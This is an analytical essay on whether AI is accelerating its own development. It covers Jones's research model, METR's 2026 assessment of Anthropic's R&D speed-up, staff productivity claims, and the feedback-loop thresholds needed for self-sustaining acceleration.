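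The feedback loop in which computers help people build better computers is at least half a century old. Engelbart's tools could make each researcher more productive but couldn't increase the number of researchers.

### Jones's model of research

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that makes this difference precise. Ord writes its central equation as:

**Rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)**

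A is the level of technology, which here means algorithmic efficiency, and the rate of improvement is how much A rises in a given time. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. The larger β is, the more research each further doubling of A takes.

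Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. With a fixed human staff, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 24%, since 2^(−0.4) is about 0.76. To keep growth steady, the laboratory would need about 59% more researchers for each doubling.

Chipmakers have been doing something like this for decades. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers from spending. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wages of graduates to find how many researchers the money could have employed. The estimate depends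 on which spending counts as chip research. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of researchers rose 8-fold by their narrowest measure for the whole industry and 26-fold by their broadest.

Chip density doubled about every two years throughout, for a total of roughly 21 doublings. With an 18-fold rise in effort, each doubling therefore took about 14% more effort than the last. If there is no duplicated effort (λ = 1), as Bloom and colleagues assume for simplicity, β is about 0.2. By that measure, chip ideas have become harder to find quite slowly, but the increases in difficulty compound.

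Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft of the study, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as the original, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first. Needing 25 times as many researchers for that seems unsurprising. The objection is fair and consistent with Jones's formula, in which a β of 0.2 means that each researcher adds more density than before but a smaller percentage. For AI the percentage is what matters, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, however efficient the software already was.

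### When better software adds researchers

A human research staff grows only when someone hires more people. If AI does the research, the number of researchers depends on how many copies the available chips can run:

**L = compute × A**

Putting this into Jones's equation multiplies A^(1−β) by another A^λ:

**Rate of improvement = δ × compute^λ × A^(1+λ−β)**

With the same illustrative values and a fixed number of chips, the exponent on A is 1.2. Each doubling of A now raises the growth rate by about 15% (a factor of 2^0.2), because the laboratory needs 59% more researchers to keep growth steady and gets 100% more without hiring anyone.

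The table compares two laboratories that start with equally good software and the same number of equally productive researchers.

| Doubling of efficiency | Fixed human staff (months) | AI staff on fixed chips (months) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14.8 | 12.0 |
| Second | 19.5 | 10.4 |
| Third | 25.8 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 34.0 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 44.9 | 6.9 |

The human laboratory takes more than eleven years over the five doublings, and the AI laboratory takes just under four.

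The acceleration occurs only if λ is larger than β. If the two values were swapped, growth would slow by 13% per doubling even with AI researchers, compared with 34% with a fixed human staff. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that today's feedback is below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

Ord traces the substitution to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and later to Hans Moravec, who applied it to AI researchers speeding up Moore's law. He says the model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, since the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

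The model's assumptions favor AI in other ways, though. Twice as many AI researchers running on the same chips have no more computation for experiments than before. The formula also uses one number for all kinds of efficiency, but a method that only reduces the computation needed for training doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the trained AI. Such a method would add researchers only if the company moved the chips it saved from training to inference.

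Humanity as a whole has had a loop of this kind, in which better technology supported more people, who had more ideas. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. Jones likewise thought that technology had kept growing exponentially because it allowed the population to grow. But a child takes over twenty years to become a researcher, while a company can start another copy of a model as soon as it has a free chip.

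### Colleagues and copies

The number of researchers is only one of the differences.

| | Human researchers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each person needs decades of education | Another copy needs only chips, memory and power |
| Speed | Changes little, with time off for sleep | Rises with better chips and software |
| Shared knowledge | Passes slowly through papers, talks and apprenticeship | Every copy starts with the same training |
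| Cost | Salaries | Running the chips, which gets cheaper as software improves |
| Judgement about what to try | The best people are still ahead | Uneven, and weak on open-ended questions |
| Learning from few examples | A few papers may be enough | Usually needs far more material |
| Physical work | People can do it themselves | Needs people or robots |

Every copy of an AI researcher is exactly as good as the first, whereas a growing laboratory usually hires the best people first and less talented people later. Bloom and colleagues allow for this decline among human researchers by measuring research effort by spending, on the grounds that less talented researchers earn less.

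Copies of an AI also share the same blind spots and tend to converge on the same tasks, so they may duplicate more work than people with different backgrounds would. If λ were 0.3 for AI instead of 0.6, growth in the example would slow by about 7% per doubling even though the number of researchers still doubled each time. But copies can read everything the others have written, and Bloom and colleagues mention that λ could be greater than 1 if researchers help each other enough. Estimates of λ from human research are therefore a weak guide to its value for AI.

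Making researchers faster avoids the duplication that comes with adding more of them. In the example, ten times as many researchers make progress about four times as fast, but the same number of researchers working ten times as fast make progress ten times as fast, provided their experiments speed up too. This is because each researcher can build on finished results that ten people working in parallel wouldn't have yet.

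Some evidence on speed comes from OpenAI's 2026 announcement, reported by The Korea Times, that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mathematicians had been stuck on it since the 1930s. The 88-hour figure doesn't account for how many copies worked on the problem or what they cost. A proof also needs no laboratory, so this is close to the best case for AI.

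How the cost of AI compares with that of human researchers depends on how hard the task is. In the NanoGPT contest, AI agents were cheap only for the easiest gains. If an AI could do everything a human researcher does but cost ten times as much, a company with a fixed budget could afford few of them.

People are still much better than AI at learning from a few examples, which is a large advantage in a field that keeps inventing new methods. But every new researcher has to learn the field from the beginning, and there is more of it each year. The economist Benjamin Jones argues that people need more and more learning before they can contribute. Bloom and colleagues cite his findings that inventors are older when they first patent something and that research teams have grown. An AI company pays a high price to train one model, but every copy then has the knowledge. If the burden of learning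 is part of the reason ideas have become harder for people to find, β could be smaller for AI.

Judgement about what to try is harder to compare, because it may take years to find out whether a research question was a good choice. The study of unpublished research questions that Salvaggio cites is evidence in people's favour, because the AI agents didn't abandon failing approaches.

Physical work limits both human and AI researchers. Gautam Mukunda, writing in The Korea Times, compares the Wright brothers with Samuel Langley, their best-funded rival. Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful, but he relied on models whose design didn't work at full size. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda takes this as evidence that feedback matters more than brilliance. It also shows that a clever researcher can find a way to get feedback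 faster, since using a wind tunnel is much quicker than building 200 aircraft. Someone still had to build the tunnel, though, and an AI would need a person or a robot to do that.

Spending on chip research pays for equipment and materials as well as salaries. Part of the 14% extra effort that each doubling of chip density has required therefore went into extra laboratories, and running more copies of an AI doesn't supply those.

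### When people still choose the questions

In 1962, Engelbart imagined dividing work between people and computers. He compared the computer to an assistant who could carry out complex procedures perfectly but failed at any step that required a larger view. The assistant would then give the person the information needed for that step, wait for them to complete it, and carry on.

The effect of such a partnership on growth depends on whether AI can replace the people in it. Suppose first that it can. Take a laboratory with 900 people and AI that does the work of another 100. Doubling the AI's efficiency raises the laboratory's effective workforce from 1,000 to 1,100. With the illustrative values, growth then slows by 20%, compared with 24% for a staff of people alone, a barely noticeable difference. AI would have to do about 59% of the research for a doubling to keep growth steady. The loop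 could therefore exist for years with little visible effect, then become important quite quickly as AI's share rose.

Now suppose that AI can do everything except choose the questions, because of what Cunningham and colleagues call a "lack of taste". If the people in charge can think of enough good questions for only twice the starting number of AI researchers, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, as it does in the fully automated laboratory. The next four doublings take 12.9, 17.0, 22.4 and 29.6 months, because any more AI researchers would have nothing useful to do. The laboratory is still about 1.5 times as fast as one with a fixed human staff, but it slows down just as steeply.

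The ceiling of twice the starting number is arbitrary, and a real laboratory could raise it. If AI took over the rest of their work, researchers who used to spend a tenth of their time choosing questions could spend all of it that way and direct ten times as much research. That gain stops once they have no more time to shift. They could also set broader questions and leave the details to the AI, but the AI would then gradually take over choosing the questions.

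A laboratory might let AI do the choosing before it chooses as well as people do. Suppose that AI chooses so badly that each researcher is only half as productive, but that the number of useful researchers can then keep doubling. The first doubling takes 24 months, compared with 12 at a laboratory where people still choose, and the AI-led laboratory stays behind for more than seven years. It completes its fifth doubling after 93 months, one month before the other laboratory. Its sixth then takes 12 months, compared with 39.

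## How much is AI already speeding up its own development?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of the research organisation METR worked inside the company to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. They published their conclusions in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it could use Anthropic's models for free.

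METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with a right answer. METR was very unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The Indian Express reports that scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scores now rise about as much in one year as they used to in two, which doesn't mean that models become twice as capable.

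The scores include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these models rule out a simpler explanation that could fit the released models alone, in which scores jumped once with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise rose at the old rate.

### Could something else explain the speed-up?

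METR saw Anthropic's figures for each area of training and is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute than before, but its use was also growing in the earlier period. Steady growth, such as a fourfold increase every year, can explain why scores keep rising but not why they start to rise faster. Compute could explain that only if its own growth had sped up.

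Toby Ord thinks compute still explains part of the apparent acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Suppose a score normally rises by 10 points a year and one very large run adds an extra 5. That year's 15-point rise looks like a 1.5-fold acceleration, but the next year the score rises by 10 again. This could happen even if compute grew steadily on average, because companies use it in separate large runs. Ord calculates from Anthropic's scores that, after allowing for the jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

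METR got the same figure, 1.4, by including models from all developers. It says the difference from 1.9 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Other methods gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, though Rodriguez reports that nearly all were close to two.

The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, before any reasoning models had been released, so part of the doubling may come from comparing a period when all leading models were reasoning models with one when many were not.

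None of these objections removes the acceleration entirely. On tasks that are easy to score, progress at Anthropic has probably sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and possibly more.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, it gains an extra year's worth of progress each year, and AI supplies 0.8 of that. Without AI's added help, progress would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2).

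The table repeats the calculation for other estimates, assuming that AI's share is always 80%.

| Present pace compared with the earlier period | Pace without AI's added help | Effect of AI's added help |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.08 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

The last column leaves out whatever help AI already gave before October 2025, so its total effect is larger.

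The timing gives the 80% guess some support, because scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the match in dates is weaker evidence. The case that AI is causing the speed-up is stronger for the months since then. A wave of hiring, a new dataset or a research breakthrough might start a speed-up, but Rodriguez points out that none of them easily explains why this one has lasted.

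Interviews also suggest that AI is helping. One researcher told METR that Anthropic had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". At Anthropic, AI mostly helps people try more ideas, and people decide which results to pursue. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

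People still direct the work, so this isn't recursive self-improvement by Anthropic's definition. It probably meets the broader definition, which allows people to stay in the process, since Anthropic's staff say their newest model helps them much more than the previous one did.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

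In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, but it also means the public is least likely to see the evidence that would best explain the speed-up.

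Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data and dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

METR's judgement still deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, partly because METR had expected something else. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, METR reasoned that returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. Most of the METR staff on the project nevertheless came to believe that progress had roughly doubled, and the redacted evidence made them take that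 conclusion more seriously. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris similarly replies to Ord that the benchmark scores are only the part of METR's case that Anthropic left in.

### Twelve times as productive?

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff estimated about half that gain from the Mythos 5 model.

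If these figures are even roughly right, Amdahl's law suggests one reason progress is only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at 45% of the research process and leaves the rest, such as waiting for experiments, unchanged. The whole process then becomes 1.7 times as fast, which matches the effect calculated from METR's estimates. In the same example, if AI had previously made people 6 times as fast, staff could truthfully report that their productivity had doubled, although the overall speed had risen only from 1.6 to 1.7 times.

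The figures may also be wrong, because people find it hard to say how long their work would have taken without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, read straightforwardly, would mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in one. It considers a gain that large very unlikely.

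In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. AI may save the most time on tasks that people would otherwise have skipped because they weren't worth the effort. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later.

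Anthropic used one of its own surveys in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the danger from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### What the companies count

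Output can be measured without asking people how productive they feel. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per engineer per day as in the years before AI wrote much of it. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies a large gain in productivity. He finds that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all show each researcher's output more than doubling. Others at METR disagree with him. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, if code accounts for a third of research output and the other inputs stay the same, a common economic formula multiplies output by the cube root of the increase in code. Eight times as much code then doubles output. But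 if AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output is only 1.6 times as high.

Anthropic reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. It also reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware notes that these figures are unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing to sell shares to the public. The same is true of the 52-fold speed-up Anthropic reports in its test of training code.

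Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure all of the company's AI research, not just the coding. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the research, with people supervising, in August 2026, up from almost none early in the year. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude's errors in judgement could affect the measure of its own progress.

Even if the index is accurate, it can't explain a doubling by itself. If the 26% is a share of researchers' time and Claude does its part instantly, people would still have the other 74% to do, so research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speed-up would have to come from AI helping with research that people lead, which is what Anthropic's staff told METR.

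OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements and is about what the system can do, not how much faster OpenAI's research has become. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

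### Has Anthropic reached its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is two years' worth of progress in one year, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

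Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was still speeding up its own development less than twofold. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

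The figure of 1.97 is below two, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may plausibly have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

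In September, Anthropic still said it had seen no sustained doubling. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, five days after METR published its assessment, it told investors that the company had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The two November statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

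Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when developers made the models, so a company that waits for the scores learns of an acceleration late. But a forecast is harder to check than a score, and Anthropic hasn't said which models it expects or how much they will speed up its research.

METR's assessment and Anthropic's filing considerably strengthen the case for a large speed-up, which until November rested mostly on companies' accounts of their own productivity. METR, an outside group, has now examined internal data and found that progress in the models has sped up too. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and says he was seriously wrong.

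### What AI still does badly

In Kirgis and colleagues' July 2026 study of unpublished research questions, AI agents could do the engineering, but the two papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and it appeared before Anthropic finished training the last two of its three new internal models. The outcome is also consistent with METR's findings, because an AI that can build what researchers ask for but can't produce acceptable research alone could still make those researchers much faster.

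Naam (2026) is more sceptical about the speed-up itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September, he argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that OpenAI's data on real research tasks show weak feedback from AI to its own development. Such tasks are a valuable check on benchmark results, because AI companies can train their models to do well on work that resembles a benchmark.

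METR's result doesn't refute Naam, because it shows an acceleration on well-specified tasks, which he considers a poor guide, and a single doubling is far from a runaway process. But the result does make it harder to argue that AI is contributing little at Anthropic. Both Naam and METR could be right if progress on messy work has sped up much less than progress on benchmarks.

Counting discoveries might show whether the acceleration goes beyond benchmarks. METR's *Notes* list an August study in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records to examine whether language models had sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. This approach suits mathematics and security better than AI research, because companies keep their best algorithms secret. A public record of algorithms would miss, for example, whatever Anthropic removed from METR's report.

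Benchmarks can also understate progress. METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Which limit has AI worked on first?

The contributions described so far are spread very unevenly across the four limits.

| Limit | What AI has contributed | How far it has got |
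|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Much of the code and some of the research at Anthropic; a 1% cut in training time from AlphaEvolve | In daily use |
| Chips | Layouts for Google's TPUs; smaller circuits for OpenAI's Jalapeño and an AMD graphics chip | TPUs in use; Jalapeño in testing; the AMD design sent for manufacturing |
| Energy | Better control of cooling; programs that finish sooner on the same power | Google reported the cooling savings in 2016 |
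| Memory | Mainly programs that make better use of existing memory | No comparable gain in the supply of memory |

Of the four areas, AI has contributed most to AI progress through algorithms, the only one where anyone has estimated that AI makes the whole process of improvement much faster. METR studied a company whose main work is software, so it would have missed an equally large effect in a memory factory, but the effects in the examples from chips and energy are all much smaller.

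AI was helping with energy use and chip design years before language models could do much AI research. Google was using machine learning to cut its cooling costs in 2016, and it described its chip-layout program in 2020. In both cases a computer could score each attempt, and Google owned the equipment or the design. AI companies have the same advantages when they ask a model to speed up their own code.

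AI's contributions to date are therefore better explained by how easy the work is to check and how much control AI companies have over it than by scarcity. Memory is probably the industry's tightest limit in late 2026, but AI has contributed least there. AI companies write their own programs but don't make memory.

People also chose all of these tasks, so the record shows what developers find useful to hand over to today's AI. A superintelligent AI could take on harder projects and might start with the scarcest input, although improving software would probably still bring the quickest results.

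## Would the improvement speed up or fade out?

AI could double the pace of research and the extra speed could still fade. As the easy improvements run out, each new one takes more work, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress steady. Cunningham and colleagues work out when it contributes enough for progress to keep getting faster without any more people or chips:

**Return to research × research response × capability response > 1**

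All three are elasticities. The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows over the long run for each 1% growth in research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. The research response is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable. The capability response is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

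Progress accelerates if the product is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. At 0.8, for example, AI supplies only 80% of the extra research effort needed to keep a steady pace.

In Jones's model, the return to research is λ/β. In the automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubled the number of researchers. The other two elasticities therefore multiply to 1, so the laboratory's progress speeds up only if λ is larger than β. A real laboratory could improve more slowly than this, because people and experiments still slow it down, or faster, because its AI might become smarter as well as more numerous.

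### Fifteen per cent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure the capability response with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute grows 2.7-fold. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency would add about 4.5 points.

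They have almost no direct evidence of how much a higher index score raises research effort, so they calculate how large the effect would have to be. To meet the condition, one extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

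The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56, so doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by 48%, while a steady pace requires 100%.

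The threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table varies only that figure and keeps their other assumptions.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort required per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Main training run, small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Main training run, largest models | 18% |
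| 3 times | Main training run, the estimate they use | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages, a 2026 estimate | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% is already enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started below 1% and can't keep growing that fast for long.

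The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the response started at zero and rose steadily across the 16 points, an average of 9% means the latest point was worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. If productivity really doubled rather than quadrupled, the average is 4% and the latest point was worth about 9%. So the calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period, but much weaker evidence that it is too weak now.

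Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the response. Older research implies that one extra point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI workers. If AI workers account for a tenth of research spending, 30% more of them would add only about 3% to research effort. To add 15%, they would have to account for at least half of that spending. Laboratories don't publish this share, but half would be very large for a company that still pays thousands of people and runs costly experiments.

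### What would a doubling at Anthropic mean?

Cunningham and colleagues published their calculation in September, two months before METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A loop too weak to sustain itself can also double the pace of improvement, so the doubling does not prove that the loop has become self-sustaining.

Suppose that staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate and that the product of the three elasticities is s. Each gain in algorithms leads to a further gain s times as large, which leads to another s² times as large, and so on. If s is below 1, the total is:

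**1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)**

A loop with a strength of 0.5 therefore eventually makes algorithmic progress twice as fast as it would be without the loop, and a loop with a strength of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. The acceleration would not continue in either case if the company stopped adding people and chips.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster Anthropic's algorithms must be improving. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, and training compute has not been growing any faster. If algorithms normally provide half the progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If they provide two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Using the formula above, a speed-up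 of 2.5 to 3 times gives a loop strength of 0.6 to 0.67, only a little above the 0.56 from the September calculation.

That is a lower bound if the pace is still rising, because a loop with a strength above 1 would also pass through a threefold speed-up on the way to a larger one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a different model and also concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. It compares AI research to an epidemic, which grows when each case causes more than one other. A small epidemic can be growing while a large one is shrinking.

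The speed-up could also be temporary. Suppose that λ and β are both 0.6, which gives a return to research of 1, and that adopting AI raises research effort 3.2-fold, but only once. Algorithms at first improve twice as fast as before. But the laboratory also uses up the easier ideas twice as fast, so the rate of improvement falls to 1.35 times its old level after a year and 1.15 times after two. Anthropic's record doesn't look like this so far. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time.

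Anthropic's staff report a twelvefold productivity gain, double what they reported for Mythos 5. For this doubling to meet the 15% threshold, the newer model could score at most about 4.5 points above Mythos 5, or about 2.3 points if experiments make up half of research effort and did not increase. Those are small gaps for two models months apart at a company whose scores are rising faster than before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also considers the staff's answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into answering and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

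METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But it says it has no confidence in this finding, because its understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says METR's view is that the pace "could, by default, accelerate further".

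The November evidence therefore makes a very weak loop less likely and a self-sustaining one more plausible, but it does not show that Anthropic's loop is self-sustaining.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra draws a much stronger conclusion. She first argues that researchers must have become far more than twice as productive. Testing an idea takes compute as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour must grow by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Since faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, she raises the figure to about 10. She compares this to researchers getting ten days of work done each day, and notes that it roughly agrees with the twelvefold gain the staff report.

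She finds that a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year if better AI keeps making researchers faster and faster researchers keep making better AI. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice its old level, the next year would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the gains compounded and the pace doubled every four months from that level, the year would bring nearly seven years' worth, and by the end Anthropic would be working at 16 times its old pace.

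But the steps behind her tenfold gain also show how hard it is to keep compounding. Labour had to rise about tenfold for overall progress to double once, and by her own account, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. The loop is also weaker than her tenfold figure suggests. If labour is half of research effort, ten times as much labour raises the total only 3.2-fold. Spread over at least 16 points on the index, that averages at most about 7% a point, less than half the threshold.

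As with the 9%, the recent figure may be higher than the average, and Cotra's argument depends only on the recent one. She does not present the extrapolation as settled. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports her view that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence, and quotes a sceptic who says METR's report "is missing too much".

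### When revenue buys chips

The loop described so far runs on a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also model an economic loop, in which better AI earns more money and the money pays for more chips, power and data. They expect this loop to be slower, so they left it out of their main calculation. A better algorithm can be used in the next training run, but revenue comes only after customers adopt the product, and it then takes time to make the chips, supply them with memory and connect them to the grid.

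The economic loop could still make up for a weak software loop. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loop has to provide the other 0.44. With the same figures, it would do so if each point on the index raised output by about 4%, leaving out data and assuming that compute is two-thirds of research spending.

That is far too much to expect for the whole economy at present, because the 16 points since early 2025 would have had to increase world output by nearly 90%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

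AI companies' own revenue, however, is growing much faster than the calculation requires. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. A single company with revenue like this can buy more chips without much effect on their price.

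Memory is so scarce that extra spending by the industry as a whole mostly raises its price. Much of the revenue also comes from selling existing abilities to new customers rather than from better models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories still fund most of their spending with investors' money, not revenue.

The rising growth rate isn't by itself a sign of feedback either. Todd explains that OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the total increases. If one company has revenue of 90 that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has revenue of 10 that grows 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

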